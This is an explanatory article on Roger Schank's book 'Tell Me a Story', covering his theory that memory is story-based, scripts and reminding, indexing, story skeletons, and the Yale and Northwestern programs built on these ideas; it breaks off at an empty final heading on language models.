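# Roger Schank's "Tell Me a Story" (1990): stories, memory and intelligence

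## What is "Tell Me a Story", and what led Schank to write it?

*Tell Me a Story: A New Look at Real and Artificial Memory* is a book by the American artificial-intelligence researcher Roger Schank (1946–2023), published by Scribner in New York in 1990. Schank argues that people store their knowledge as stories, and that they understand a new event when it reminds them of an old story. In his view, intelligence consists largely of finding and telling the right story at the right time, and a machine would need the same kind of memory to count as intelligent.

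Schank uses "story" broadly to mean a remembered or invented account of events, usually with a goal, a result and a lesson. A teller can shorten it to a single sentence. *Schank* (2007), a blogger's notes on the opening chapter, quotes the book's claim that "Human memory is story-based" and its slogan linking memory to talk, "We know what we tell, and we tell what we know."

Schank trained as a linguist and taught at Stanford from 1968 to 1973 and at Yale from 1974 to 1989, according to Northwestern Engineering's obituary, *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*. At Yale he worked closely with the social psychologist Robert Abelson. He co-founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 and founded the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. In Steve Lohr's obituary, *In memoriam*, the psychologist Steven Pinker remembered Schank's work as required reading for a graduate student in the late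 1970s.

In 1989, the year before the book came out, Schank moved to Northwestern University to set up the Institute for the Learning Sciences with a ten-year, $30 million grant from Andersen Consulting. In *Where's the AI?* (1991), he reported that the Institute had so far concentrated on educational software. The ideas in *Tell Me a Story* are older than the Institute and grew out of the Yale group's attempts to make a computer follow a very simple story.

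### From sentences to scripts

Schank's first interest was machine translation. He assumed that people who move easily between two languages must hold meanings in a form that belongs to neither. He spent years designing such a form, which he called conceptual dependency. It replaces verbs with a small set of basic acts, so that the representations of "give", "take", "buy" and "sell" all include a transfer of possession.

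Schank kept having to add things to the notation that were not in the sentences he was representing. In *Language and Memory* (1980), a look back over ten years of work, he gives the example "I like books", whose meaning he could not represent without adding that the speaker reads them. In another example, someone offers a friend a piece of chocolate, and the friend replies that they have just had an ice cream cone. To understand that the friend means no, the listener has to work out that the ice cream has already satisfied the wish that the chocolate would satisfy. Schank concluded that inference was the main problem in understanding language, and that inference required a good deal of knowledge about the world.

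To represent whole texts, the group linked events into causal chains, in which each action produces a state and each state makes the next action possible. This worked unless a story left out obvious steps. If a character walks into a restaurant and later pays, no series of small causal steps connects the two events. Readers connect them because they have been to restaurants. Schank and Abelson called this knowledge a "script", a set of expectations about what happens next in a familiar situation, and introduced the idea in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975).

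Schank wrote out the restaurant script, from the customer's side, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, also from 1975. It has four roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes:

- Entering: go in, find a table, walk to it, sit down.
- Ordering: get a menu, read it, choose, tell the waitress.
- Eating: receive the food and eat it.
- Exiting: ask for the check, tip the waitress, pay the cashier, leave.

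Eating and paying define the script; the other steps can vary, as they do in a cafeteria. In one of Schank's sample stories, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless, and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. "The waitress" and "the chef" sound natural even though neither has been introduced, because the script already includes them. Readers also assume that John sat down and that the hamburger arrived, though the story mentions neither.

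A program could do the same once it had the script. The Yale group's program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) processed a story in which John sits down, receives a menu from the hostess, orders lobster, gets quick service, leaves a large tip and goes. Wendy Lehnert, one of Schank's students, reported in *What Makes SAM Run?* that the program could then answer that John ate lobster, that the waiter brought it and that John paid the bill, none of which is in the text.

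When SAM was asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, a plain "no" would have been enough, but the program added that the hostess did. Lehnert got this result with a simple rule. Customers in the script always receive a menu, but the person who hands it over can vary, so a question about the menu is most likely about that person. The program compared the question with the script, found the part that could vary, and supplied the correct value.

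SAM had this competence only inside its script, as Lehnert acknowledged. If John sues the restaurant because his chair collapsed, the script doesn't contain the event that explains the lawsuit. A person knows that smoke coming out of a wall is alarming, unlike smoke from the barbecue pit of a steak house. Lehnert thought a program would need much stronger inference, or some higher-level structure, to tell the difference.

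### Why scripts were not enough

Schank and Abelson knew from the start that scripts cover only standard situations. One of their 1975 examples is a man who wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get some arsenic. Readers have no script for this, but they understand it at once. Schank and Abelson explained such cases with "plans", which were general knowledge about goals and the ways people pursue them, so novel situations alone did not refute the theory.

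The more damaging problem came from psychology. Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner found in 1979 that people trying to recognise what they had read confused stories about visits to the dentist with stories about visits to the doctor. The original theory could not explain this, though most people would have expected it. If a reader understands one story with a dentist script and the other with a doctor script, and stores each with its own script, the two should stay separate. Schank considered a broader "health care visit" script, but saw that people might just as easily confuse the dentist's waiting room with an accountant's. He also explained that his own field had missed the problem because AI programs of the time stored almost no memories that could be confused.

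Schank concluded that people do not keep a dentist script in memory in one piece. They assemble it when they need it from scenes that many situations share. They store what happens in the dentist's waiting room with their memories of other waiting rooms, and after a while it loses its connection with the dentist. Schank called the structures that organise this shared material "memory organization packets", or MOPs.

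Scripts also left out the details of individual experiences, because a script was built from what many experiences had in common. Legal Seafood was a restaurant in Boston where customers paid before they ate. Someone who has been there and later walks into another pay-first restaurant will probably think of Legal Seafood, and that one memory is a better guide to what comes next than their general knowledge of restaurants.

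### Reminding and a memory that changes

Schank sketched his answer in papers of 1980 and 1981 and developed it in the book *Dynamic Memory* (1982). The answer centres on reminding, the process by which a new event or story brings an old one to mind. In the best-known example, Schank told a friend that his wife always overcooked his steak, and the friend said this reminded him of a time in England, thirty years before, when he could not get his hair cut as short as he wanted.

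Steaks and haircuts have almost nothing in common on the surface, but according to Schank, who repeated this explanation in *Information Is Surprises* (1996), the two experiences fit the same abstract description. In both, someone had agreed to perform a service and did not do it the way the other person wanted. His friend had stored the haircut under a label of this kind, which Schank calls an "index", and the complaint about the steak led to the same label. The match is useful because it suggests an explanation. Perhaps the barber held back because the request seemed too extreme. In Schank's telling, his wife held back for the same reason, because she thought he wanted his steak too rare.

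Learning begins with an expectation failure, an outcome that differs from what a person expected based on memory. In *MOPs and Learning* (1981), Schank traced the steps for a diner who orders rudely and gets no food. The diner stores the failure in memory at the step where a customer states the order. But that step in the restaurant script is only a copy of a step in a general "ordering" scene, which shops and other services also use, so the record of the failure moves up to the general scene. When the same person is rude in an auto parts store and again gets nothing, they remember the restaurant, compare the two failures, and look for a reason. If they find it (people who serve others dislike rudeness), they correct the general scene, and the correction applies wherever they order anything. Schank acknowledged that people often have to be told the reason and that some never find out.

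Repeated reminding can also produce a new structure. A person who knows only table service will find the usual sequence broken on a first visit to Burger King, where customers pay before they sit down. A first visit to McDonald's then reminds them of Burger King. After a few more such visits the reminding stops, because the person now knows how fast food works. In Education Futures' *Roger Schank on Invisible Learning*, Schank later defined a dynamic memory as one that can "change its own organization when new experiences demand it".

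The dentist confusions come from an experiment, and they are evidence against the idea that scripts sit in memory as sealed, separate units. The steak is one anecdote, and the rude diner is a thought experiment. None of these establishes Schank's 1980 claim that all understanding works by reminding. He considered the obvious objection that nobody who walks into a restaurant feels reminded of restaurants. He answered that they are reminded, but that the more apt a reminding is, the less it feels like one. He may be right, but his answer also means that asking people what came to mind will not settle the question.

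### Stories against logic

Schank took a side in an older dispute by putting particular experiences at the centre of his account. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving had distinguished episodic memory from semantic memory. Episodic memory is memory for particular events a person has lived through, such as an afternoon at Sea World. Semantic memory is memory for word meanings and general facts, such as that whales are mammals, apart from the occasions on which the person learned them. Lehnert noted in the SAM paper that researchers generally agreed people have both, but disagreed about which one people use to retrieve an answer.

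Schank already favored the episodic view of memory in 1975, when he described scripts as what remains after the same sequence of actions has happened often enough. In *Knowledge and Memory* (1995), an essay that restates and extends the book's theory, he and Abelson went further and denied that semantic memory exists separately. They proposed that Schank, who had taught at Stanford for five years, does not look up the fact that Stanford is in California but can derive it from any of hundreds of stories about his time there. The example shows that a person could get the fact this way, but not that he has no stored fact as well. Schank and Abelson admitted that the evidence, including the study of patients with amnesia, could support more than one reading.

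Schank and Abelson call the opposing view the "logician model". It holds that knowledge consists of facts, principles and rules of inference, and that a thinker solves a problem by reducing it to first principles and reasoning from there. They mention Mr. Spock of *Star Trek* as the popular parody, but the model also had a real research programme behind it. When Schank arrived at the Stanford AI laboratory, researchers there worked mainly on proving theorems, playing games and computer vision, and many later "expert systems" ran on explicit rules. Schank and Abelson instead favoured case-based reasoning, in which a person or program solves a new problem by retrieving an old one and adapting its solution.

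In the SAM work, Lehnert wrote that to settle by deduction whether the waiter gave John the menu, a program would need to know that a menu usually changes hands once in a meal, that one person hands it over, and that the host and the waiter are different people. The program could then deduce "no", but it would have no reason to add who had given him the menu. Lehnert's point about usefulness is fair, but it supports scripts more than stories, because a restaurant script is itself a list of general facts that somebody wrote down in advance. The case for stories has to rest on the later work about reminding.

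Schank and Abelson also objected that a rule given without context is hard for listeners to judge or remember, because they have nothing to attach it to. They imagine a man who cannot decide which of two women to marry. A friend who just names one of them doesn't help him, and a general rule about what makes a good wife is not much better. If the friend tells him about a similar choice and how it turned out, he is likely to listen. The example appeals to common experience, but it is mostly about what persuades people rather than how they store what they know.

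### The book and the 1995 essay

In December 1995 Northwestern University Press published a paperback of *Tell Me a Story* in its Rethinking Theory series, with a foreword by the literary scholar Gary Saul Morson and a new subtitle, "Narrative and Intelligence". In its description, the publisher pitches this edition partly at students of narrative and raises the question of what they and AI researchers might have to tell each other. The main text seems to have kept the pagination of the 253-page Scribner edition, since the chapter list for the Northwestern edition in José Ángel García Landa's *A Bibliography of Literary Theory, Criticism and Philology* also ends on page 253.

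The book has eight chapters. The first, "Knowledge Is Stories", states the thesis, and the next two cover where stories come from, why people tell them, and how they understand other people's stories. "Indexing Stories" and "Shaping Memory" are about how memory works. Schank then turns to story skeletons, the standard plots, such as betrayal, into which tellers fit particular events, and to the stories that members of a culture share. The last chapter, "Stories and Intelligence", returns to what it means to be intelligent.

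The 1995 essay is a separate work, but parts of it, including the definition of a script, repeat the book's first chapter almost word for word. It fills the first 85 pages of a volume edited by the psychologist Robert S. Wyer Jr., which also contains replies from other researchers. Schank and Abelson organise the essay around three propositions: that virtually all human knowledge is based on stories about past experiences, that people interpret new experiences through old stories, and that what they remember depends on whether and how they tell it. Abelson brought in material on belief, such as his interviews with people convinced of extrasensory perception. When he asked why they believed in it, they told him about things that had happened to them rather than citing data or famous psychics.

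The essay also qualifies its slogans. The two authors call their own style "probably prone to overstatement" and say that no definitive body of evidence yet favours either side. They concede that word meanings, arithmetic and grammar are not made of stories, and defend the claim mainly for what people tell one another in ordinary conversation.

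## How does Schank say memory stores, finds and changes stories?

Plain facts seem the hardest thing to explain if memory consists of stories. In their 1995 essay, Schank and Abelson argue that an apparent fact is either a very short version of a story or something a person works out from a story when needed. One of their examples is "I was born in New York". Nobody remembers being born, so Schank knows where it happened only because somebody told him. If a listener seems interested, he can explain why he was born in Manhattan when his parents lived in Brooklyn, or how two overzealous Air Force officers came to give their son the middle name Wilco. A less patient listener gets the short version, which sounds like an entry read off a form, though Schank and Abelson deny that memory contains any such entry.

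The two authors are harsher about the example "Whales are mammals." They cannot remember a conversation in which they needed to know how whales suckle their young, and they think an intelligent system would learn more about whales by treating them as fish. They think what people really know about whales comes from the story of Jonah or a trip to Sea World, and the rest is rote learning from school.

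The birthplace example is better than the Stanford one, but both leave open whether memory also holds the fact itself. A man who had forgotten both anecdotes could presumably still say where he was born. The whale example weakens Schank and Abelson's case, since a fact learned by rote is still in memory. A general fact also supports inferences that a memory of visiting Sea World can't. Someone who knows that whales are mammals can work out that a whale species they have never heard of feeds its young on milk. Schank and Abelson grant that such predictions are possible and reply that people hardly ever need them. That may be true of everyday talk, but it doesn't settle what memory contains.

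### How a story gets its label

According to the chapter notes in *Schank*, the book lists several kinds of stories that people remember: official stories (the versions that employers, schools, churches or governments want people to give), invented stories, firsthand and secondhand accounts, and stories common to a whole culture. A story is useless if its owner can't find it again, so each one needs an index, and usually several. In the essay, a holiday in Maine goes into memory under "the time I almost drowned" and "the best lobster I ever tasted", rather than under the place and year.

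In the book's fourth chapter, Schank gives indexes a common structure of theme, goal, plan, result and lesson. A theme is a general concern in someone's life that produces goals. According to the notes in *Schank*, he does not consider an account without a result or a lesson to be a story, and he expects people to forget it.

Another reader's notes, *[Reading] Tell Me a Story, Chapter 4* (2006), reproduce one of his worked examples. One speaker remarks that people trying to prove themselves may do things they don't want to do, so as to appear cool. Another remarks that a person in a group sometimes behaves irrationally in ways they would avoid if alone. The wording is quite different, but Schank gives both remarks the same index:

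- Topic: group acceptance
- Goal: appear cool
- Result: feel lousy
- Lesson: be yourself

A listener who stored one remark this way could retrieve it on hearing the other, along with any of their own stories with the same label.

The index includes details that the second remark never mentions, such as looking cool, feeling bad afterwards and being oneself. The remark could equally be a comment on a lynch mob or a stock-market panic. Schank accepts that listeners supply the missing details from their own concerns. He writes that "One person's indices are not another's" and that no story has a single right index, but he thinks people share a vocabulary and a method for constructing indexes. The example shows only what the method produces, so a reader would still have to guess how to index a new remark.

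Schank also thinks people search memory differently depending on why they are talking. When someone wants advice, the listener looks for an advisory story. The lesson matters most in these stories because it can apply to other subjects. A proverb is a very short advisory story. When people are just talking about a topic, they offer observation stories, which are indexed differently because people find them in a different way.

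### Understanding as matching

Schank describes understanding as a process in which the listener picks out the kind of elements that label their own stories, finds a story of their own that fits, and tells it back. *[Reading] Tell Me a Story, Chapter 1* (2006), by the same reader, quotes the book's conclusion that "Storytelling and understanding are functionally the same thing". From the reply, the first speaker can also judge whether they were understood. Schank says people feel "really understood" when the answering story captures an important generalization that covers both stories.

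According to the notes in *Schank*, listeners find a matching memory by asking themselves, in effect, whether they remember an event in which they had a similar goal for a similar reason. The match can't depend on people and places, because no two people have exactly the same experience.

Schank and Abelson test this idea by imagining a listener who knows only three stories and answers everything with one of them. Hardly anyone would call that understanding, but most people would if the listener had ten thousand stories and a sound way of choosing among them, even though the process is the same. They assume that the story told in reply is the only evidence of understanding. A speaker can also ask questions about what the listener has just heard, as the Yale group did when testing SAM.

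Matching can go wrong even when everyone is paying attention. The essay retells the anthropologist Volney Stefflre's unpublished study of remote Indigenous villages in Chile, where young Peace Corps volunteers arrived in the early 1960s. The villagers had met soldiers, teachers and officials, but never visitors so earnest, polite and eager to help. They decided that the volunteers must be ministers. They treated the volunteers with reverence but ignored everything they said about medicine, birth control and sewage, because they assumed ministers would know nothing about these subjects.

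When listeners easily find a matching story of their own, they also stop processing the one they are hearing and wait for their turn to speak. Schank's summary of the chapter, as quoted in the notes, is "We can not learn from other people's stories". Five years later he and Abelson wrote only that people are "not likely to directly learn" from them, and allowed an exception for a story that connects strongly with something the listener already knows and makes them rethink it. The exception matters because Schank also thinks that good teachers tell stories.

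### The steak and the haircut

Schank and Abelson divide the stories in memory into two groups. Some are stories that a person has understood and can tell to illustrate their beliefs. Others interested the person but never quite made sense. When an expectation fails, people are reminded of a story from the second group. This feels peculiar, and they wonder why the story came to mind.

The haircut in England, which came to mind when Schank complained about his steak, was a story of this second kind. (The essay makes clear that the friend who told it was Abelson.) The people, places and services were different, but the events share a goal, a plan and a result, in the terms of the book's index. Each man wanted something done to an unusual degree, asked the person doing it, and got a more ordinary version. Both events are also puzzling, because someone who has agreed to do a thing would normally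 do it as asked.

The lesson was that a request can seem too extreme to be meant seriously. Schank could check this explanation only with his wife, since nobody could ask the barber.

This example doesn't fit easily with the book's fourth chapter, where Schank writes that the lesson provides the central part of the index. Here the lesson came out of the comparison, so it can't be what led Abelson from the steak to the haircut. The essay explains such cases better by making the anomaly the central part of the index, meaning the contrast between what someone expected and what happened, together with the goals involved.

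That still leaves a lot of freedom, as a second pair of events in the essay shows. Someone in Chicago watching a wrecking ball hit a concrete support repeatedly, with little effect, thinks of a bullfight in Spain where the matador could not make a clean kill. Schank and Abelson list four possible links: the frustrated observer, the inept worker, the blocked goal, and the noble object that holds out against the odds. They then say that only one coherent reading caused the reminding, and choose the worker who picked the wrong method for the job, which is plausible, but the other three fit too. The theory can supply four indexes for a reminding after it has happened, but it is some way from predicting one, and they concede that they do not yet know which shared elements dominate the matching.

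### What telling does to memory

Schank argues in the fifth chapter that people have to tell an experience to someone in order to remember it. The teller condenses the experience into a piece short enough for conversation, and further tellings usually make it shorter, according to *Chpt 5 Shaping Memory, P.114* (2007), the first blogger's notes on that chapter. Only the gist stays in memory. Schank defines gists as "structured sets of events that function as a single unit in memory", in a passage quoted in *Schank Chpt.6* (2007). The essay mostly calls the gist an "index" too, which confuses the label with the thing it labels. If Schank is right, and Abelson had told the haircut story before he recalled it thirty years later, he was remembering mostly the version he had made by telling it.

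Details that the teller leaves out tend to fade. Someone who describes a great restaurant but never mentions the lovely park they visited beforehand will eventually lose the park from the story. A teller may also add a nice detail without being sure it is true. After a few repetitions, it becomes a permanent part of the gist, and the teller cannot distinguish it from the rest.

To explain why telling should matter so much, Schank and Abelson imagine a man who spends a day alone. He gets a haircut, buys groceries, shops for shoes, fills out tax forms and watches television, and he never mentions the day to anyone. He does not forget any of it in the practical sense, since he will recognise the grocery store next week and won't fill out the forms twice. But he has stored each part with others of its kind, as in the 1982 theory, so the day's events are no longer linked to each other. If someone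 later asks how he got to the store, he can only infer that he walked, because he usually does. Telling the story would have kept the events together in his memory.

Schank advises people who want to forget a bad experience to tell the story once, soon afterward, and never again. He says the first telling replaces the scattered details with a single edited version, which then fades if they don't retell it.

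The claim is weaker than it first sounds, because Schank and Abelson also count telling a story to oneself. If private rehearsal is enough, part of the theory is just the familiar point that people remember what they rehearse. The more distinctive part is that a listener's expectations shape what the teller remembers.

Schank names six operations that turn a gist into a story for a particular occasion: distillation, combination, elaboration, creation, captioning and adaptation. Distillation reduces events to a few propositions and puts them into words. Captioning shortens a story so much that only people who already know it can follow it, as in the joke about prisoners who shout out the numbers of jokes instead of telling them.

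Schank asked a student with acting experience to tell one story for several purposes. In the first version, the student backs his Volvo into a concrete planter at a gas station. The police come, he doesn't get a ticket, and he feels like "such a zero". When he has to blame the accident on his poor eyesight, he combines the story with one about a gap in his field of vision, and leaves out the police and his embarrassment. He also says that "what must have happened" is that he was driving forward, which suits the new point better than backing up. Pretending to apply for a driving job, he says he only nudged the planter at about three miles an hour.

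In a longer version, told to hold people's attention, the student adds that the station owner can't understand how anyone could be so stupid. The student had no access to the owner's thoughts, so he worked them out by imagining himself in the owner's place. The versions show how much one person can change a story on request, but not that his memory changed, because nobody asked him afterwards what had really happened. Schank and Abelson admit that he was unusual, since most tellers settle on one version and keep it.

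### Story skeletons

People usually borrow one of these standard plots to explain a messy stretch of life. In one example, a woman describes her two friends' marriage as a betrayal: the husband made sacrifices for his wife's career, and then she gave up work and spent her time jogging and going to support groups. Schank and Abelson point out that the storyteller could turn this into a story of devotion just by adding that the husband still loves his wife and hopes she will return to her former self. Once the storyteller has settled on betrayal, she will take in new evidence for it more readily than evidence against it.

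The danger is greater when people do this to their own lives. Schank and Abelson collected divorce stories from a group of teachers. One woman tells hers as the story of a critical, demanding husband and a wife who wanted more independence. She had taken a job in another state before anyone mentioned divorce, but she covers this possibly decisive step only with the phrase "when I came down here". They suggest that she says so little about it because there is no socially acceptable story skeleton for a wife who splits up her family for a job.

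Two of the other tellers had married each other after an affair. She says she had married an older man for guidance and outgrown him. He says he had looked for a wife to replace the mother who died when he was nine. Each brings up the affair and insists that it was not the cause. Schank and Abelson think this shows both could see that another skeleton fitted. They may be right, but the researchers had no independent record of these marriages, and a story with a familiar plot can still be true.

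Politicians do the same with public events. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying more than 200 passengers. President Reagan called it an understandable accident, Margaret Thatcher spoke of the right to self-defence, and Libya's press agency called it state terrorism. Some years earlier, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, Reagan had called it "an act of barbarism". Schank and Abelson conclude that the politicians are "all equally right" and that in a sense there is no truth apart from interpretation.

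Their own material doesn't support this. Reagan's version relied on the plane having descended towards the ship, but an Iran Air instructor insisted that it would not have done so. Senator Sam Nunn pointed out that the ship's computer tapes might contradict what its captain had believed. A skeleton can affect which facts people choose, but not whether the aircraft was climbing.

Schank also discusses Tawana Brawley, a Black teenager who said that a group of white men, including police officers, had raped her. He accepted the *New York Times* finding that she had made the story up. He says it succeeded at first because it combined two story skeletons: the kidnapped girl, which journalists were looking for, and the Black victim of a racist attack, which activists were looking for. He thinks it failed because it didn't match the standard stories about rape that doctors and police used, which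 she didn't know.

*Reactions to Schank* (2017), a blogger's critique of the book, objects that evidence undid Brawley's account. The newspaper article that Schank quotes repeatedly uses the word "evidence", including for signs that she had spent much of the four days at her former apartment. A later book by *Times* reporters describes an emergency-room doctor who found no injuries while Brawley still seemed only half conscious, before she had told much of a story. The objection is a good one, because a mismatch with a standard story might make an investigator suspicious but would not establish where she had been. The blogger agrees with Schank that story skeletons filter what people take in, and notes that the US Navy later gave a similar explanation for the crew's misreading of the airliner.

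Schank argues more broadly in that chapter that much of what people need to know to get by in a culture consists of its shared stories. An American who speaks good French can still be lost in a French café without knowing the local story of how a visit goes. Proverbs condense many stories into one prediction, and myths provide heroes to copy. Children and teenagers are still collecting their stories, but adults have already thought up everything they will tell, so they "needn't think at all after a while", according to a line quoted in the notes in *Schank*.

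This remark is odd in a book that treats storytelling as a mark of intelligence. In *Story-based Reminding*, Schank (1999) calls stories almost the opposite of scripts. People tell a story when something departs from the norm, so stories are attempts "to cope with complexity", while scripts save people the trouble of thinking. But a story someone has told a hundred times also saves them that trouble. Schank and Abelson accept this, and describe listeners as torn between looking for a story that will let them stop thinking and wanting to see something as new. A person with a large stock of well-indexed stories can compare a new event with more of them, but is also more likely to find one close enough that they stop looking.

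## What does the book ask of an intelligent machine, and has one been built?

Early in the book, Schank asks what would make a person very intelligent if knowledge consists of stories. According to a reader's notes on the first chapter, he wonders whether it means having a great many stories, being better at finding relevant ones, or applying a story from one subject to another. He answers in the last chapter with seven "dimensions" of intelligence, which a blogger lists in *Schank Final Chapter* (2007). Each makes a demand on a memory full of stories:

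- Data finding is the ability to get reminded. People may want an experience back because of who was there, where it happened or what it taught them, so each story needs several indexes.
- Data manipulation means changing an old story to suit a new situation. Schank thinks that the better people are at this, the more creative they are.
- Comprehension means connecting new stories to old ones and working out where other people's actions fit.
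- Explanation starts from failure. Memory has to supply expectations definite enough to turn out wrong.
- Planning is mostly copying, as when a cook follows a recipe. Schank treats the ability to create a brand-new plan as a hallmark of intelligence.
- Communication goes beyond reporting what happened. A good teller reworks a story until it expresses an insight that was not obvious in the original.
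- Integration means taking in the stories that other people tell. In the 1995 essay, a listener may use a new story to fill a gap in an old one, or as evidence for a belief they are unsure of.

Schank and Abelson give a good example of data manipulation. They told a graduate seminar about Swale, a racehorse that had won important races and was found dead at age three, and asked the students why it had died. The students suggested murder plots, drug overdoses and stress. One answer borrowed the story of the singer Janis Joplin: Swale got too rich too young, couldn't stand the success, and lived in the fast lane. Schank and Abelson conclude that even a creative answer is an old story rewritten to fit.

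The Joplin theory is ingenious but almost certainly wrong, because a horse doesn't know that it is rich. Under Schank's seven dimensions, people get credit for finding and adapting an explanation, but not for checking whether it is true.

### Three stories and ten thousand

Schank calls performance in conversation "an excellent measure of intelligence". The thought experiment about listeners with three stories and listeners with 10,000 shows how much that measure can detect.

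The essay's argument begins with an even simpler listener, who has only one story and tells it whatever anyone says. This listener only has to notice when the other person has stopped talking, and perhaps not even that. The other two listeners both pick out elements of what they hear, compare them with the labels on their stories, and tell the story that matches most closely. Schank and Abelson argue that, since nobody can look inside a head, an observer can judge only how well the reply fits.

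Schank had given a reason to doubt that the process is the same. He recalls in *Where's the AI?* that when he arrived at Yale in 1974, a colleague had a program that recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten. It compared each sound with ten stored examples and chose the best match. Schank decided that this wasn't AI, because the method was unlikely to "scale up" to every word in English. He then applied the point to *Tell Me a Story*, arguing that finding the right thing to say is trivial for someone with three stories, but someone with thousands has to be clever about finding one quickly.

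So the outline stays the same while the hard part changes. A listener whose three stories are about food, war and marriage can sort them by subject. Among 10,000 stories, hundreds will be about food, and the indexes have to separate them by goals and lessons. (By 1991 Schank could imagine a computer that simply compared each sound with every word in the language, but he avoided saying whether it would count as AI.)

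Whether a reply fits also depends partly on who is judging it. Schank and Abelson found four plausible links between a wrecking ball and a bullfight. A generous listener could find an equally good link to a story that a machine had picked at random.

### Who makes the indexes

In a passage from the fourth chapter, quoted in a reader's notes, Schank adds that people would probably not grant a machine "real intelligence" until it had made up its own indexes, or labels. His reason is that "No one teaches us how to index, after all."

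The essay's test depends only on whether the story fits, while the book's test depends on who labelled the stories. A machine using 10,000 stories that experts had labelled by hand could pass the essay's test and fail the book's. A machine that labelled its own experiences badly would pass the book's test but fail the essay's.

Two machines could always give the same replies and still differ in intelligence if only one of them created its own labels. When something new happened, the machine with supplied labels would have to wait for a person to file the new story. Schank also ties AI to learning in *Where's the AI?*, where he writes, "Real AI means a machine that learns", and compares a program that never changes to a dog that never improves on its mistakes. He accepts that by this definition nobody had yet done any AI, although some researchers had made interesting attempts.

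The index test doesn't specify how much help a machine may have. Schank says people make up their own way of seeing the world while following "generally accepted parameters", so a designer could presumably supply a general scheme, such as goal, plan and result, and let the machine fill it in. His claim that nobody teaches people to index is doubtful. Parents tell children the moral of a fable, and Schank thinks people get many of their stories from their culture. A machine that learned some of its labels from people would be in much the same position as a child.

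### What Schank's institute built

Schank's group at Yale made an early attempt to build such a memory. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) describes CYRUS, a program that implemented his dynamic memory model and stored the travels and meetings of a former US Secretary of State as cases. Several later case-based systems adopted its memory design.

The Institute for the Learning Sciences aimed at something more practical. Schank had grown impatient with programs that worked on only a few examples. FRUMP, a successor to SAM, covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on roughly 75% of the news stories about them. A sponsor in the Defense Department wanted to use it, which meant hiring people to add more knowledge, and after a year it was only slightly more reliable. A later program that read bank transfer messages took about thirty person-years to build, even though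 its subject was very narrow. Schank decided it would be most useful to work on "case-based teaching", in which a computer gives a learner an expert's story when it is relevant.

One result was ASK TOM, a library of one- to four-minute video clips of a consultant talking about the trust banking industry. In *ASK TOM*, Schank, Ferguson and colleagues (1991) describe how a user finds a clip. The user starts from a diagram of the people and organisations in trust banking, clicks on a part of it, and gets a list of clips grouped under lessons such as "Correct trouble at its source". The chosen clip appears in the middle of the screen, surrounded by eight stacks of related clips: background, results, examples, context, warnings, opportunities, alternatives and indicators. Each related clip is shown with the question it answers. Clicking on one moves it to the middle, with its own related clips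 around it.

Using ASK TOM feels a little like talking to an expert, but the user does most of the thinking. Schank and colleagues write that the system contains "only a trivial algorithm" and almost no information about the clips beyond the links between them. They relied heavily on the user to find a suitable case and adapt it. Schank called such a system "not wholly intelligent" but far better than one without an expert's knowledge.

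People also wrote the links between stories. The institute went on to build more than a dozen ASK systems, and Cleary and Bareiss explain the work behind them in *Practical Methods for Automatically Generating Typed Links* (1996). Professional indexers listed the questions each story raised and the questions it answered, then linked stories whose questions matched. This took about five person-weeks for each hour of video. As the indexers got used to the material, they also stopped thinking of questions a beginner would ask.

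Cleary and Bareiss tried to automate the linking of stories. They used a form much like the index in Schank's book, with slots for an agent's role, goal, plan and outcome. A rule could then link two stories as alternatives if their agents had the same goal but different plans. Two undergraduates filled in the forms for stories about military logistics, and the program proposed about 120 links. Expert indexers judged about 80 correct and another 20 nearly correct.

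The students had trouble filling in the forms. They spent about 160 hours on 40 stories, roughly twice as long as an experienced indexer would have needed to link them by hand, and they found it hard to describe similar stories consistently. That difficulty counts somewhat against Schank's claim that everyone constructs indexes by the same method, although the sample was only two students working on an unfamiliar subject. Schank could also reply that people index without being aware of it, so they may be bad at doing it deliberately.

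### A story at the right moment

A learner has to ask ASK TOM a question, but beginners often don't know that they need help. Robin Burke's *Strategic retrieval of tutorial stories* (1993) describes SPIEL, a program that offered stories without being asked. It monitored trainees as they practised selling Yellow Pages advertising in a simulation, and had a library of about 200 video stories from real salespeople.

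In Burke's example, a trainee visits the owner of a roofing company at home. The owner is out, so the trainee makes small talk with his wife, Lucy, and never discovers that she keeps the company's books. A button lights up to offer a warning. If the trainee presses it, a salesperson on video describes visiting an auto-glass shop where a woman sat watching a soap opera. She turned out to be the owner's wife, and she approved both the advertisement and the money.

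SPIEL found the story in several steps:

1. A person watched the video and wrote an index that set what the salesperson had assumed (she is a housewife who will make small talk) against what was true (she is a business partner who will help to decide).
2. The program combined this index with nine general strategies for telling stories. One strategy is to tell a story about a mistaken assumption when the student seems to be making a similar one.
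3. From each suitable combination, the program worked out in advance what a trainee would have to do to make the story relevant, and stored this as a set of rules.
4. During the simulation, it compared the trainee's actions with the rules. When a set of rules matched, it offered the story, with a short introduction and closing advice.

SPIEL could also show the same video to a trainee who was rude to Lucy and lost the sale, as an example of a better approach. The story would be useful because the salesperson did the opposite of the trainee, so looking for the most similar story would not have been enough.

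SPIEL therefore did its own data finding, and within the simulation it could pass a small version of the reply test. It fails the index test because a person wrote every index. As Burke acknowledged, it also worked in an unusually easy world. The trainee could do only what the program's interface allowed, so nothing new could happen. SPIEL's strategies also did not look for distant analogies, such as the one between the steak and the haircut.

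These libraries were small too. Edelson (1992) thought that a case-based teaching program could improve on a human teacher because it could instantly retrieve stories from very large collections. SPIEL had about 200 stories, and an ASK system about education had about 350.

Schank was still working on the same problem in 2015, when *Finding Artificial Intelligence Through Storytelling* covered ExTRA (Experts Telling Relevant Advice), his program for the US defence research agency DARPA. The program was meant to give people an expert's story at the moment they needed it. Schank's example was a ship whose boiler caught fire in the Suez Canal. The captain started to put out the fire, but a superior ordered him to keep going because corrupt officials might seize the ship if it stopped. Schank later described the situation to another captain, who also said full speed ahead.

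In an interview the same month, Schank said that a storytelling computer would be "a step toward simulating the right things" (Faggella, 2015, *The Call for a Storytelling Computer*). He contrasted it with IBM's question-answering system Watson, which he thought had effective algorithms but no human insight. But he did not think a storytelling computer would be enough, because it would not adapt to its user or get smarter. He wanted a machine that improved with every interaction, and thought an "intelligent teacher" was possible within 10 or 20 years if someone paid for it.

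### Language models and agents

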